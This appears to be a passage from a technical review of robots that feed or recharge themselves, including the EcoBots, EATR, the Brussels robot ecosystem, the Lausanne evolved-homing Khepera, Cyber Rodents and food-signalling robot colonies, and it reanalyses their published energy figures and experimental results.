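Melhuish and colleagues published enough figures to trace the energy from the flies to the robot's wheels. They burned dried flies in a calorimeter and measured 87.68 joules per fly. Eight flies therefore contain about 701 joules, roughly a sixth of a dietary calorie.

A single cell produced about 20 microwatts on average, at 0.35 volts. Eight in a row give 160 microwatts at 2.8 volts, about a twenty-fifth of the power of the small solar cell that Tilden specified. The energy that the capacitors release in each burst is

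*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²)

where *C* is their capacitance, *V*₁ is the voltage at which the circuit starts to release energy and *V*₂ is the voltage at which it stops. All three are fixed, so every burst should use the same amount. The published totals fit this well: 9.5 joules over 150 moves in the endurance tests and 2.67 joules over 42 moves in the short runs on flies both come to about 0.063 joules a move.

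The waiting time is this energy divided by the power *P* coming in:

*t* = *E*/*P* = 0.063 / 0.00016 ≈ 400 seconds

In theory, the robot could move every six or seven minutes. It made 42 moves in 6.2 hours, or about one every nine minutes, which is reasonable given that some energy leaks away.

| Fuel and cathode | Energy in food (J) | Moves | Hours | Energy released (J) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
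| Sugar, oxygen, 50 cm | 3,400 | 38 | 15.3 | 2.43 | 0.07% |
| Peach, oxygen, 50 cm | 330 | 38 | 7.7 | 2.43 | 0.75% |
| Flies, oxygen, 50 cm | 676 | 42 | 6.2 | 2.67 | 0.39% |
| Flies, oxygen, until exhausted | 701 | 150 | 264 | 9.5 | 1.35% |
| Flies, cathodes wetted with ferricyanide, until exhausted | 701 | 296 | 45 | 18.51 | 2.64% |

The yields in the 50-centimetre runs are a poor measure of how well the bacteria digest each food, because those runs ended at the lamp with food still in the cells. In the runs to exhaustion, which are more informative, wetting the cathodes with ferricyanide gave almost twice as many moves in about a sixth of the time, but it used up a chemical that the robot couldn't replace.

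The endurance figures also contradict the paper's claim that the robot repeated its cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days. At that rate it would have moved more than a thousand times, but it made 150 recorded moves in 264 hours, an average of one every hour and three quarters. It probably slowed down as the bacteria ran out of food. The average power reaching the motors, sensor and radio was only about 10 microwatts. If each burst lasted two to three seconds, as in the short runs, EcoBot-II was active for a total of five to eight minutes in 11 days.

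Flies yielded more than this in bench tests, where single cells with oxygen cathodes converted an average of 15.9% of the flies' energy into electricity over 27 days, although those cells were fed three times.

### EcoBot-III

The team's next robot had to run without people adding food or water. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a machine that collects both from its surroundings, digests the food and expels the waste. The robot had 48 fuel cells in two tiers of 24.

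According to The Engineer, the robot moved along a steel track in a temperature-controlled enclosure, between a supply of liquid waste and a supply of tap water. It drew the waste into a stomach, and a pump sent the digested liquid to the upper tier of cells. The overflow ran down to the lower tier and then back to the start, so that the bacteria could extract more from it. Once every 24 hours, another pump squeezed the undigested sediment into a litter tray. *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut* (Edwards, 2010) explains that the robot also had to keep taking in water because evaporation was drying it out.

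EcoBot-III has a very simple survival drive. Its only job was to collect food for the energy to collect more food. *Microbial fuel cells*, a review of the technology, counts it as the first self-sustainable robot to take in food, digest it and get rid of the remains. It also comes closest to the Bristol team's standard for true autonomy. But people chose the food, put it at the end of a track and kept the room warm, so the robot never had to search for anything.

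EcoBot-III ran for seven days, until a mechanical pump broke and someone had to intervene. EcoBot-II's endurance tests lasted longer, but someone had to wet its cathodes. Edwards reported in a news article that EcoBot-III used only 1% of the energy in its food. The article doesn't include the measurements behind this figure, but it is close to the 1.35% for EcoBot-II.

John Greenman, the team's microbiologist, said in Scientific American's *Human Waste-Powered Robots May Be Future of Machines* that fuel cells could last 20 or 30 years because they have no mechanical parts that can fail. The gut that supplies them does have mechanical parts, and each pump that replaced a human helper used some of the robot's energy and gave it another way to break down.

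Ieropoulos planned a stricter test for EcoBot-IV, in a closed arena where maggots would hatch into flies for the robot to catch. The team would know how long the robot could run on its starting energy, so if it ran for longer, it must have caught and digested flies. That would be much better evidence of energy autonomy than seven days on a track. By then the group was also finding other uses for its fuel cells, and CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots* describes the group's plan for a portable urinal that would generate electricity at music festivals.

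### Why the robots did nothing unexpected

The Bristol team was surprised to find that its bacteria could digest a whole housefly without mechanical chewing, leaving only fibrous parts of the wings and legs. In bench tests, cells using ferricyanide initially produced twice the power of those using oxygen, but after about a week the ferricyanide cells were getting worse and the oxygen cells better. Waste was the most persistent problem, and EcoBot-III had to purge it daily, partly to avoid poisoning its own microbes.

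These surprises were all about chemistry and bacteria. In their accounts of Gastronome, SlugBot and the EcoBots, the builders describe no complex behaviour that they hadn't planned.

The most obvious reason is EcoBot-II's simple control circuit, which connected two light sensors crosswise to two motors and had set voltage levels at which the robot started and stopped. The robot could not learn, and it had no descendants whose wiring might vary. Tilden's walking robots also had simple circuits, but an obstacle could change their gait. EcoBot-II encountered no obstacles as it moved across an open floor, a little over a centimetre at a time.

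The other reason is energy. The eight cells supplied 160 microwatts, and any power used by a more flexible controller would lengthen the wait before the next move. Melhuish and colleagues expected this difficulty. They imagined robots that would interrupt a task to eat a fallen apple, and so would have to choose between working and refuelling, but they pointed out that monitoring, planning and finding food also use energy.

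The team may also have missed something, since they recorded mainly distance, time and temperature, and ran only two endurance tests. But they probably didn't miss much, because the robot had so few parts and moves.

Only the robot's bacteria could evolve. Melhuish and colleagues note that a mixed population can adapt to a new food as some species flourish and others decline. Such adaptation might change how often the robot moved, but the robot was wired so that the bacteria could not influence its direction.

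A simulation suggests that robots with little power can still develop new behaviour if their controllers can change. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes work by Lowe and colleagues, who gave simulated robots an artificial metabolism based on a microbial fuel cell and let their controllers evolve. The robots evolved a simple form of active vision, moving a camera in anticipation of what they would sense next. Because the robots were simulated, the researchers could test many controllers without waiting for a real fuel cell to digest flies.

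### EATR and the corpse-eating robot

In Wilkinson's day, public fears about robots that eat already went far beyond what the machines could do. He regularly received letters from people who worried that robots able to feed themselves would escape human control and might develop a taste for meat.

In July 2009 a military project caused the same fear on a larger scale. Robotic Technology Inc. was designing the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a vehicle that would gather plant material and burn it to generate electricity. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the work. On 7 July the company building the engine announced that it had completed the first stage of development, and Fox News and other outlets then reported that the robot could fuel itself with human bodies.

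Cyclone Power Technologies (2009), the engine company, replied on 16 July that EATR was "strictly vegetarian". It said the robot's fuel would be twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime. The company had a product to sell, and its denial mostly concerns what the developers intended. It also said in the same statement that its engines can run on "virtually any fuel", so keeping EATR to plants would have depended on the robot's ability to recognise them rather than on the engine.

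The robot did not have that ability yet. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported later that month that the developers were still working out which sensors it needed and hoped to have the recognition software within a few months. They also had to find a way for the robot to cut up its fuel and load it into the combustion chamber. Robert Finkelstein, the president of Robotic Technology, described the first phase as merely fleshing out the concept. A demonstration of the engine and combustion chamber together was not due until April 2010.

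So when the stories appeared, no EATR had gathered any plant matter or corpses. The episode shows what people feared such a robot would do, but provides no evidence about how a robot with a survival drive behaves.

### Swimming robots and robots that absorb parts

Later builders designed robots for water, where a robot can take in food and liquid together. *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* presents a soft mouth and a fuel-cell stomach for this purpose. Row-bot, a swimming robot modelled on an insect, has a single fuel cell as its stomach and opens its mouth to replace the fluid inside. The voltage of a capacitor determines when it swims and when it feeds. Unlike EcoBot-II, Row-bot spends part of its energy on getting more, so it has a survival drive, but the drive is still a fixed voltage threshold.

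*Neural Networks Predicting Microbial Fuel Cells Output for Soft Robotics Applications* proposes improving on this by training a network to predict how the voltage will change after a meal. The robot could then feed at the best moment instead of waiting for a set voltage. Timing matters a great deal for a robot with one fuel cell, because a badly timed meal may leave it too little energy to reach the next. This learning would change only when the robot feeds, not how it otherwise behaves.

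Power remains the main obstacle. *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism*, a review from January 2026, describes the lack of a suitable, long-lasting and renewable power source as a central problem for very small robots and sensors. *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, a review from April 2025, still introduces robots that digest their food through Gastrobot and the three EcoBots.

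*Robot Metabolism*, a 2024 paper by a group at Columbia University that *Science Advances* published in 2025, describes robots that take in building material instead of fuel. The robots consist of modules called Truss Links and grow by adding links from their surroundings or from other machines. In the experiments, structures that had broken apart on impact joined up again, and a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of links form another tetrahedron.

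The group suggests that such machines could one day form self-sustaining "robot ecologies", as long as they have a steady supply of parts. In all the physical experiments, however, a person at a keyboard controlled the links, either with direct commands or by starting scripts that ran without feedback. The robots could grow and repair themselves only under an operator's control, and they had no survival drive to make them look for parts.

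## Robots that must return to a charger: the Brussels and Lausanne experiments

A robot that recharges from the mains gets far more power than one that digests flies, but it usually can't work while it recharges, so its designer has to decide when it should stop work and go to the charger. Many designers set a battery level at which the robot goes to recharge, as the Johns Hopkins engineers did. In the 1990s, researchers studied harder versions of the problem. In Brussels, other devices drained the charger's supply, and in Lausanne, nobody programmed the robot to recharge.

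### The basic cycle

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, described a working robot's life as a cycle of work, finding fuel and refuelling. In a 2010 thesis on how robots should manage their energy, Wawerla reviews this idea and explains that the cycle changes two quantities, energy and money. Work uses energy and earns money for the robot's owner. Looking for fuel uses energy and earns nothing. Refuelling restores the energy, but the robot may have to pay for it from its earnings.

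The robot can keep repeating this cycle only if its energy level doesn't drift towards a limit. Suppose its battery holds 100 units, and each cycle uses 70 but restores only 65. The robot starts each cycle five units lower than the last and runs out in the seventh. Survival here is a constraint on the robot's work, not the purpose of that work. Wawerla objects that the scheme describes what a robot does without explaining how to make it do it, and that it leaves out the trip from the charger back to work.

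A robot that exists only to work should sometimes not come back. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, considered jobs that lose value with time, such as rescuing trapped miners. Suppose one charge earns a reward *R*₀, a full cycle takes a time *T*, and the value of work shrinks by a factor β in each unit of time. A robot that goes on recharging forever earns

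*R*₀ + *R*₀βᵀ + *R*₀β²ᵀ + … = *R*₀/(1 − βᵀ)

The robot could instead use the energy for the trip back to do a little more work, and then stop for good. This earns *R*₀ + *R*₊, where *R*₊ is the value of the extra work.

Suppose a robot works for an hour on each charge, has a two-hour cycle, and could work ten more minutes by using the energy it needs to return to the charger. If its work loses half its value every hour, the extra ten minutes add 11% to *R*₀, while all the later cycles together add 33%, so it should recharge. If the work loses half its value every 20 minutes, the extra minutes add about 4% and the later cycles less than 2%, so it should keep working until its battery is empty.

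This limits Omohundro's argument about instrumental self-preservation. A goal gives a robot a reason to keep running only when its future work is worth more than what it gives up to survive. A robot with a survival drive would return to the charger either way.

### Two needs at once

Spier and McFarland (1997) thought that a robot with a single need was too simple for studying decisions, and proposed two needs instead. Wawerla disagrees, because a robot that both eats fungi and collects them for its owner has only one resource but still faces a hard choice. But two needs do create a problem that a robot can't solve by tracking a single battery level, since one need gets worse while the robot satisfies the other.

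A hypothetical robot needs food and water from two sources four steps apart. Its food and water deficits each grow by one unit per step, except that a step spent eating or drinking lowers the matching deficit by three. The robot dies if either deficit reaches 20. The obvious rule is to reduce whichever deficit is larger.

| Step | Event | Food deficit | Water deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts at the food | 10 | 9 |
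| 1 | Eats once | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | Reaches the water | 11 | 14 |
| 6 | Drinks once | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | Reaches the food | 16 | 15 |
| 11 | Eats once | 13 | 16 |
| 15 | Reaches the water and dies | 17 | 20 |

After one mouthful, the robot's other deficit is larger, so it leaves. This rapid switching is called dithering. It kills the robot even though both sources are inexhaustible and the robot always goes to the one it needs more. If the robot stayed at each source until the matching deficit reached zero, it could survive indefinitely, and neither deficit would ever exceed 17.

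McFarland's alternative also takes account of what is within reach. It starts from an earlier analysis with Richard Sibly, which measured the robot's overall trouble as the sum of its squared deficits, *d*ₐ² + *d*_b². If consuming resource A lowers *d*ₐ at a rate *r*ₐ*k*ₐ, the sum falls at a rate of 2*d*ₐ*r*ₐ*k*ₐ. The robot should therefore choose A when

*d*ₐ*r*ₐ*k*ₐ > *d*_b*r*_b*k*_b

where *r* is how available a resource is and *k* is how quickly the robot can consume it. McFarland and Spier later combined *r* and *k* into a single "cue", which the robot works out from its sensors. It multiplies each cue by the matching deficit and pursues the resource with the larger product.

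Suppose the cue is 1 at a source and one third at four steps away. The robot in the table would first compare 10 for food with 3 for water, and eat. It would eat twice more, then leave when the comparison was 1 for food against 4 for water. It would reach the water with deficits of 5 for food and 16 for water, and could continue this way indefinitely. The rule makes the robot opportunistic, because it keeps using a source it has reached until the other need is much greater.

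Spier and McFarland compared this rule with four others in simulation, using worlds with different layouts and robots with different sensor ranges. Their graphs, as Wawerla reads them, show that serving the larger deficit did poorly. So did a more elaborate rule that calculated the cost of each option. But when the robot followed the elaborate rule and took the nearest resource whenever the one it needed was out of sight, it did about as well as with cue times deficit. Even a robot that always took the nearest resource did remarkably well. (In the example above it would never leave the food, and would die of thirst.)

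Switching back and forth between actions is less dangerous when each switch takes little time or energy. In *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection evaluated in a robotic survival task*, Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003) gave a Lego robot a simulated metabolism. It "ate" on dark floor tiles and "digested" on bright ones, and would "die" within nine minutes unless it did both. One controller always chose the action with the strongest drive. The other, which imitated circuits in the vertebrate brain, also gave extra weight to whatever action was already under way.

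In the basic test, both controllers kept the robot alive for more than an hour in every run (nine with the brain-like controller and ten with the simpler one). The brain-like controller kept the robot's store of undigested food almost full 25% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the simpler one. Girard and colleagues then added a grooming action that did nothing for survival. With the simpler controller, a hungry, dirty robot switched back and forth between eating and grooming, but it could do both on the same tile, so switching didn't require long journeys like those in the table.

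### The Brussels robot ecosystem

McFarland and Spier also tried the cue-times-deficit rule on real robots, in an arena at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. A robot that couldn't see a charger had an energy cue of zero, so the product was zero however low its battery was, and the robot never searched for one. They solved this by adding a small constant cue, which represented the likelihood that there was a charger somewhere.

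A team under Luc Steels created the arena with McFarland's help. *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (Steels, 1994) describes small Lego robots that recharged by driving between two disks, which touched rods at the top and bottom of the robot. A blue light marked the charging station. Boxes elsewhere in the arena held yellow lamps that drew on the same limited supply of electricity as the station, and when all the lamps were fully on, they drained it. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again.

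A robot had to leave the charger and deal with the lamps to get enough charge later. *The Robot Ecosystem*, a Constructor University page about the project by the group of Andreas Birk, who worked on it for years, describes dealing with the lamps as a job "which is paid in energy".

In Steels's version, each behaviour was a short rule that added something to the speed of each wheel. All the rules ran at the same time, and no part of the program chose between them. One rule kept moving the speed a tenth of the way towards a default value of 150. Another slowed the robot when current was flowing into its battery. The robot's attraction to blue light increased as its battery ran down, and its attraction to yellow light increased when it needed energy and the charger was supplying little.

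Several useful behaviours came from combinations of these rules:

- No rule told a robot to attack the lamps. It was attracted to the yellow light and hit the box, its obstacle rule made it back away, and the light attracted it again. This went on until the lamp was dim, so a brighter lamp got more knocks.
- No rule told it to park. If it hit the side of the charging station on its way to the blue light, it backed off and tried again until it was between the disks.
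- No rule told it when to leave. As the battery filled up, or the lamps took more of the supply, less current flowed in and the default speed took over.

These behaviours were intended, because Steels looked for rules that would produce them as side effects. He reports that parking happened "reliably", but doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

### Cooperation without a rule for it

With two robots, one could dim the lamps while the other charged. Steels saw that one robot might exploit the other by staying on the charger while its partner worked until it ran out of power. He therefore set up the experiment so that neither robot could survive alone, which would make it in each robot's interest to let the other charge.

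Steels reports that people unfamiliar with the design thought the robots were cooperating, although nobody had programmed them to. Each robot responds only to light, contact and its own battery, but the two can end up taking turns. A robot leaves the charger when the current falls, which frees the charger for the other one. It then goes to the lamps because it is still short of energy, and any lamp it dims leaves more current for the other robot.

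This is weak evidence of cooperation. Steels gives no survival times, charging times or counts of dimmed lamps, and untrained observers can't tell whether one robot is helping the other or the two just happen to be in different places. He also writes that the system "works with one agent as well as two", which is hard to reconcile with a design in which one robot can't survive without a partner. Cooperation could be tested by comparing how long robots lasted alone and in pairs, with the same number of lamps per robot.

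The evidence of exploitation is weaker still, because Steels reports no case of it and describes it only as a danger that the design should prevent. He also planned for a robot to switch off the charging station's light to hide it from a rival, or turn on extra light to help a partner find it, but he doesn't describe a robot doing either. In an extension, a robot could ask another to leave the charger. Steels writes that this made better use of the available energy, but again gives no figures.

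Later versions included the "head", a camera that could turn and tilt but couldn't drive to the charger, so it had to cooperate with the mobile robots. Birk and colleagues also modelled the ecosystem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, a game in which each player gains by not contributing but all do badly if nobody contributes. Dimming lamps fits because one robot does the work and every robot can use the current. The model shows what could happen in such an arena, but it isn't a record of what the robots did.

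Steels also used a simulation of the arena to try to have a robot learn its rules. The robot tried out a new link between a sensor and a behaviour for a short time and noted its highest and lowest battery levels. It kept the link if the midpoint between them was higher than before. Birk objected that this was too slow to save a robot in immediate danger, and proposed a faster signal, in which using more power was bad and using less was good. A robot pushing against a wall uses more, and one that has reached the charger draws less from its battery. However, a robot that stops moving also uses less, so a robot guided only by the fast signal could learn to stand still. Wawerla notes that Birk published no performance results for this method.

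### A robot that evolved to recharge

In Brussels, people wrote the rules that sent robots to the charger. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), left this to artificial evolution. They worked in Lausanne with a Khepera, a two-wheeled, 70-gram robot 55 millimetres across, in an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of small lamps in one corner was the only light in the room, and the floor beneath it was black. Whenever the robot passed over the black area, its simulated battery was instantly and fully recharged.

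A small neural network controlled the robot. Eight of its twelve inputs came from sensors for nearby objects, two from light sensors, one from a sensor for the colour of the floor and one from a sensor for the battery level. The inputs fed five intermediate units, which also received their own previous outputs and so gave the network a short memory. Two output units set the wheel speeds. The robot's genes were the 102 numbers that set the strengths of the connections and the thresholds of the units.

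Each generation consisted of 100 sets of genes, which the one physical robot tried in turn. Between generations, the program mutated the selected sets and mixed some of them in pairs. The experiment ran for 240 generations, or 24,000 trials, over ten days. The researchers intervened only to replace blown bulbs.

A full battery lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds each, or about 20 seconds. A robot that recharged could live longer, up to a limit of 150 steps. The fitness function was

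*F* = (1/150) Σ *V*(1 − *i*)

*V* is the average wheel speed, from 0 to 1, and *i* is the highest proximity sensor reading, from 0 in open space to 1 right beside an obstacle. The sum covers every step of the robot's life, but steps on the black area earn nothing. The robot therefore scores by moving fast and keeping away from walls, and the formula does not include the battery or the charger.

Floreano and Mondada had first evolved robots to drive around a corridor, using a fitness function that also rewarded driving straight. They removed the reward for driving straight in the recharging experiment, so a robot could score reasonably well just by spinning in the middle of the arena. They saw this as a possible result and wanted to find out whether recharging would emerge instead.

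### Why recharging paid

Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest fitness a robot could reach in practice was about 0.7. A robot that scores 0.7 per step and never recharges lasts 50 steps, so its total is 0.7 × 50/150, or about 0.23. The table compares this with other strategies, assuming that a robot returns to the charger with five steps of charge left and that each visit takes three steps.

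| Strategy | Steps alive | Steps that score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recharges | 50 | 50 | 0.23 |
| Recharges once | 98 | 95 | 0.44 |
| Recharges whenever it runs low | 150 | 141 | 0.66 |
| Goes to the charger and stays there | 150 | Very few | Close to 0 |

Recharging almost triples a robot's score by giving it more time to drive around, although recharging itself scores no points. Even one accidental pass over the black area nearly doubles the score, so evolution could favour robots that crossed it by chance long before any of them steered towards it.

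The last row shows why robots scored no points on the charger. A robot on the black area never runs out of energy, so without this rule it could have spun its wheels there and collected points until the limit of 150 steps. The rule was almost unnecessary in this arena. The black area was small and in a corner, so the walls kept *i* high, and Floreano and Mondada found that the formula gave values very close to zero there anyway. The rule would have mattered much more with a larger charger in the middle of the room.

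They suggested repeating the experiment with no fitness function, by copying the robots that lived longest. In the same arena, this would probably have evolved robots that parked on the charger, since it never ran out and driving would no longer earn points. A survival drive on its own might therefore have led to duller behaviour.

### What the best robot did

Floreano and Mondada used a laser device to track the best robot of the last generation while they recorded the activity of its network. The robot drove across the arena at nearly full speed, turned sharply at the walls, and usually made three or four turns before heading for the charger. It arrived with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for five steps, or just under two seconds. It then turned around and left as quickly as possible.

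They also placed the robot at four spots equally far from the charger, with either a full battery or enough charge for six steps. It avoided the black area when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. When they switched off the lamps, the robot moved around much as before until about a third of its charge was left, and spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably in search of the light. These tests are much better evidence than the descriptions from Brussels, because the researchers changed the battery level and the light separately and recorded a different response to each.

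The narrow margin makes sense given the scoring. A refill takes the same time whether the battery is empty or half full, so a robot that returns late makes fewer visits and loses fewer points. But a robot loses only 0.014 points during three steps on the charger, and it can lose more than 0.4 if it misses the charger on its first trip. So returning with two seconds to spare is worthwhile only for a robot that almost never misses.

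One intermediate unit became more active as the battery ran low. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced, and Floreano and Mondada concluded that the robot had developed an internal map of the arena. That conclusion may be too strong, because the light and the distance to the walls differ from place to place. The activity of a unit connected to those sensors would therefore vary with position even if the robot didn't use it as a map.

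Recharging was instrumental, because the robot's score depended only on driving. This gives Omohundro's argument some support, but no Khepera worked out that it had to keep running, and none could learn during its life. Selection produced recharging instead, by discarding robots that stopped too soon over thousands of lives. The designers also made recharging easier to evolve by giving the robot a battery sensor and putting the only light in the room above the charger. They never specified recharging, but they had hoped to see it, so it wasn't unintended.

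### Limits of the Lausanne experiment

The battery was simulated in software, and the robot drew its real power through a cable. Its own battery would have lasted about 40 minutes and needed another 30 to recharge. Floreano and Mondada calculated that the experiment would have taken around six years with real charging. The simulation left out much of what makes recharging difficult, since the robot didn't have to line itself up with contacts or wait for the battery to fill.

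Even the best robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres and at most by three centimetres. It could reach the charger from the same positions if it was already moving, because its network then had recent activity to draw on. Floreano and Mondada thought more evolution might have fixed this, as the scores were still rising when they stopped. They also repeated the experiment from different random genes and got similar performance in 150 generations.

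Obstacles were a more serious problem. When the arena contained small round obstacles from the start, the robot never learned to return regularly. The researchers then added them after the robot had learned to find the charger, and let evolution continue for almost 1,000 hours. Even then, the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions. A robot that returns with two seconds of charge left has no time for a detour, and the fitness function did not directly reward keeping a reserve. Floreano and Mondada suspected that their method would not scale to harsher surroundings unless robots could also learn during their lives. The Cyber Rodent project later combined evolution and learning in this way.

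## Robots that forage, mate and signal: Cyber Rodents and the food-signalling colonies

The Lausanne robot that evolved to recharge was alone in its arena and could not learn during its life. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist in Japan, built robots that shared an arena, learned from experience and passed on their settings by mating. He described these "Cyber Rodents" as a platform for studying adaptive agents under "the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction". The Lausanne researchers also went on to study groups, examining what happens when a robot's light shows its competitors where the food is.

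### The Cyber Rodents

A Cyber Rodent was a wheeled robot 22 centimetres long, with a camera and an infrared port. It recharged from battery packs through electrode "teeth", according to *Look Who's Evolving Now*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. To mate, it copied its "genes", the main parameters of its program, to another robot by infrared.

MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) reported that the robots also received a reward when they approached a battery or lined themselves up to mate. One robot sat still during the magazine's visit, and Doya called it lazy because it wouldn't spend energy to get a reward. Doya thought the robots might in time develop territories and alliances, but the article reports no cases of either.

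In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) let a colony evolve for 1,000 generations. All of these experiments ran in simulation because hundreds of generations on real robots would have taken too long. The group had already found that behaviour from the simulator carried over to the hardware.

Four simulated robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 batteries. Each robot body hosted 20 individuals that took turns controlling it, so the population was 80. Each individual controlled a robot for up to 288 seconds in total, split into three periods with different companions.

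A robot's energy fell with every time step and rose with every battery it captured, and a robot that ran out died. When two robots faced each other and exchanged genes, each robot's chance of producing offspring rose in line with its energy. The program then drew the next generation at random from the offspring, with no fitness function.

This set-up combined selection by death and reproduction with a reward signal. Each individual had to learn from scratch how to catch batteries, wait for a partner and mate. It earned one point for each battery and each successful mating. Of its 51 genes, 46 tuned this learning, partly by adding extra rewards along the way. The other five determined when the individual looked for batteries and when it tried to mate.

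### Foragers and trackers

The robots could mate only face to face, so a robot that saw both a battery and the lamp on another robot's tail had to choose between them. Some, which Elfwing and Doya called foragers, always went for the battery. Others, the trackers, followed the tail-lamp if they had enough energy and waited for the other robot to turn round.

Elfwing and Doya ran the experiment 70 times, ten times with each of seven numbers of batteries. Foragers took over in 33 runs and trackers in 28. In the other nine, distinct groups of both coexisted. But for four of the seven battery numbers, the population with the most offspring was a mixed one. If mixing had nothing to do with success, we would expect that for about one of the seven.

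To find out why neither type took over, Elfwing and Doya took individuals from the best mixed population with four batteries and put them together in fixed proportions, repeating each mixture 100 times. An individual's number of offspring works out at roughly

*f* = *n*(*e* + *e*′)

where *n* is how often it mates, *e* is its own energy at mating as a share of the maximum, and *e*′ is its partner's. Foragers averaged 0.81 and trackers 0.77, whatever the mixture. This gives a forager about 2.5% more offspring per mating, so it does better than a tracker as long as it mates at least 97.5% as often.

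Whether it does so depends on its companions. Two foragers meet face to face less often because neither waits for the other, though foragers in an all-forager population still averaged about 10 matings each. A forager among trackers can chase batteries while the trackers wait. The table applies the formula to the measured averages.

| Mixture | Matings per forager | Matings per tracker | Offspring per forager | Offspring per tracker |
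|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth trackers | 10.6 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Seven-eighths trackers | 12.9 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 |

Foragers and trackers each do better when most of the population is the other type. Elfwing and Doya counted offspring and found that the two types were equally fit at about 25% foragers. Below that share, foragers leave more offspring on average than trackers, so their share rises; above it, they leave fewer, and their share falls. In an arena of four robots, 25% means one forager and three trackers that adjust to its movements.

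Elfwing and Doya call the foragers parasitic and compare them to cheaters that avoid the effort of looking for a mate, although the trackers lose little to them. A forager just drives towards a battery and does nothing to its companions. The trackers' number of offspring rose by only about 8% as trackers went from a quarter of the population to all of it.

The controlled tests give little support to OIST's suggestion that the mixture gave the robots their best chance of multiplying. The trackers had split into a "strong" type, which almost always waited, and a "weak" type, which waited only with plenty of energy and a battery close by. Foragers alone averaged 16.2 offspring each, and strong trackers alone averaged 19.7. The best mixture tested reached 19.9, but selection tended to lead the population to stable three-way mixtures that averaged only 19.1 and 19.3, slightly below strong trackers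 alone.

The split also depended on how the designers arranged the genes. The five genes that controlled the choice between battery and mate were together at the start of the genome, so an offspring had only a 0.8% chance of inheriting a blend of both parents' strategies. Elfwing and Doya acknowledge that more mixing could have made two separate types impossible. The designers also supplied the waiting behaviour, and evolution only determined when the robots used it. But the designers did not specify that a population should divide into two types, and OIST describes the results as unexpected.

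In more recent work from the group, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) studied which rewards evolve when energy determines birth and death, according to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*.

### Lights that gave the food away

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues in Lausanne gave robots a way to signal but no rule about when to use it (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007). Ten robots searched an arena three metres square for food. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath and sensing its shade. Each robot could light up a blue ring that the others could see from any direction.

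The robots had no battery to keep charged. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food, lost one for each twentieth of a second at the poison, and couldn't die. The food stood for energy only in that it raised a robot's fitness score, so the experiment is more about competition for a resource than about survival. Producing blue light carried no direct penalty, but attracting others could lower a robot's score because only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

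The genome consisted of 30 eight-bit genes, each setting the strength of one connection in a small neural network to a value between −1 and 1. Two of the network's ten inputs were for food and poison, and the other eight were for the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and turned the blue light on or off. The network did not change with experience, so the robots' behaviour could adapt only through evolution.

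Floreano and colleagues started with random genes and ran 100 colonies for 500 generations in simulation. They compared colonies of ten identical robots with colonies of ten unrelated ones. In half the experiments, they bred from the best 20% of individuals, and in the other half from all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and ran controls with the blue lights disabled. They then put evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved the same way.

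When the robots in a colony were identical and selection acted on whole colonies, a useful signal evolved in all 20 repeats. In 12 of them, robots lit up near food and the others approached blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near poison, and in seven of those the others avoided blue light. Signalling at the food earned more points (about 260 compared with 197), yet no population changed from the worse system to the better one in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would make robots misread one another.

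Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended instead to light up away from the food, but in 17 of 20 repeats they still approached blue light. Mitri's (2009) doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, reports that having lights reduced these colonies' performance by 4.7%. In the other three combinations of relatedness and selection level, having lights raised performance by 7.1% to 16.7%.

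### Why the signalling never stopped

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) investigated why robots would keep approaching a light that their competitors had good reason to hide. They used unrelated robots with a slightly larger genome of 33 genes.

The researchers first made the robots flash at random, so that no robot could choose when to signal. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and their blue light became concentrated there. From the tenth generation on, robots were reliably attracted to blue. The light indicated where the food was because the robots were there, although nobody had designed it to do so and the robots had not evolved to flash for that purpose.

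Mitri and colleagues measured how much it gave away. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view by the amount of blue light. They then worked out how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, and combined these four shares into an index:

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*)/ln 4

*H* is the Shannon entropy of the shares, the same measure that Wang and colleagues used for genetic diversity. The index is 0 if the light gives no information about where the food is and 1 if it shows the direction perfectly.

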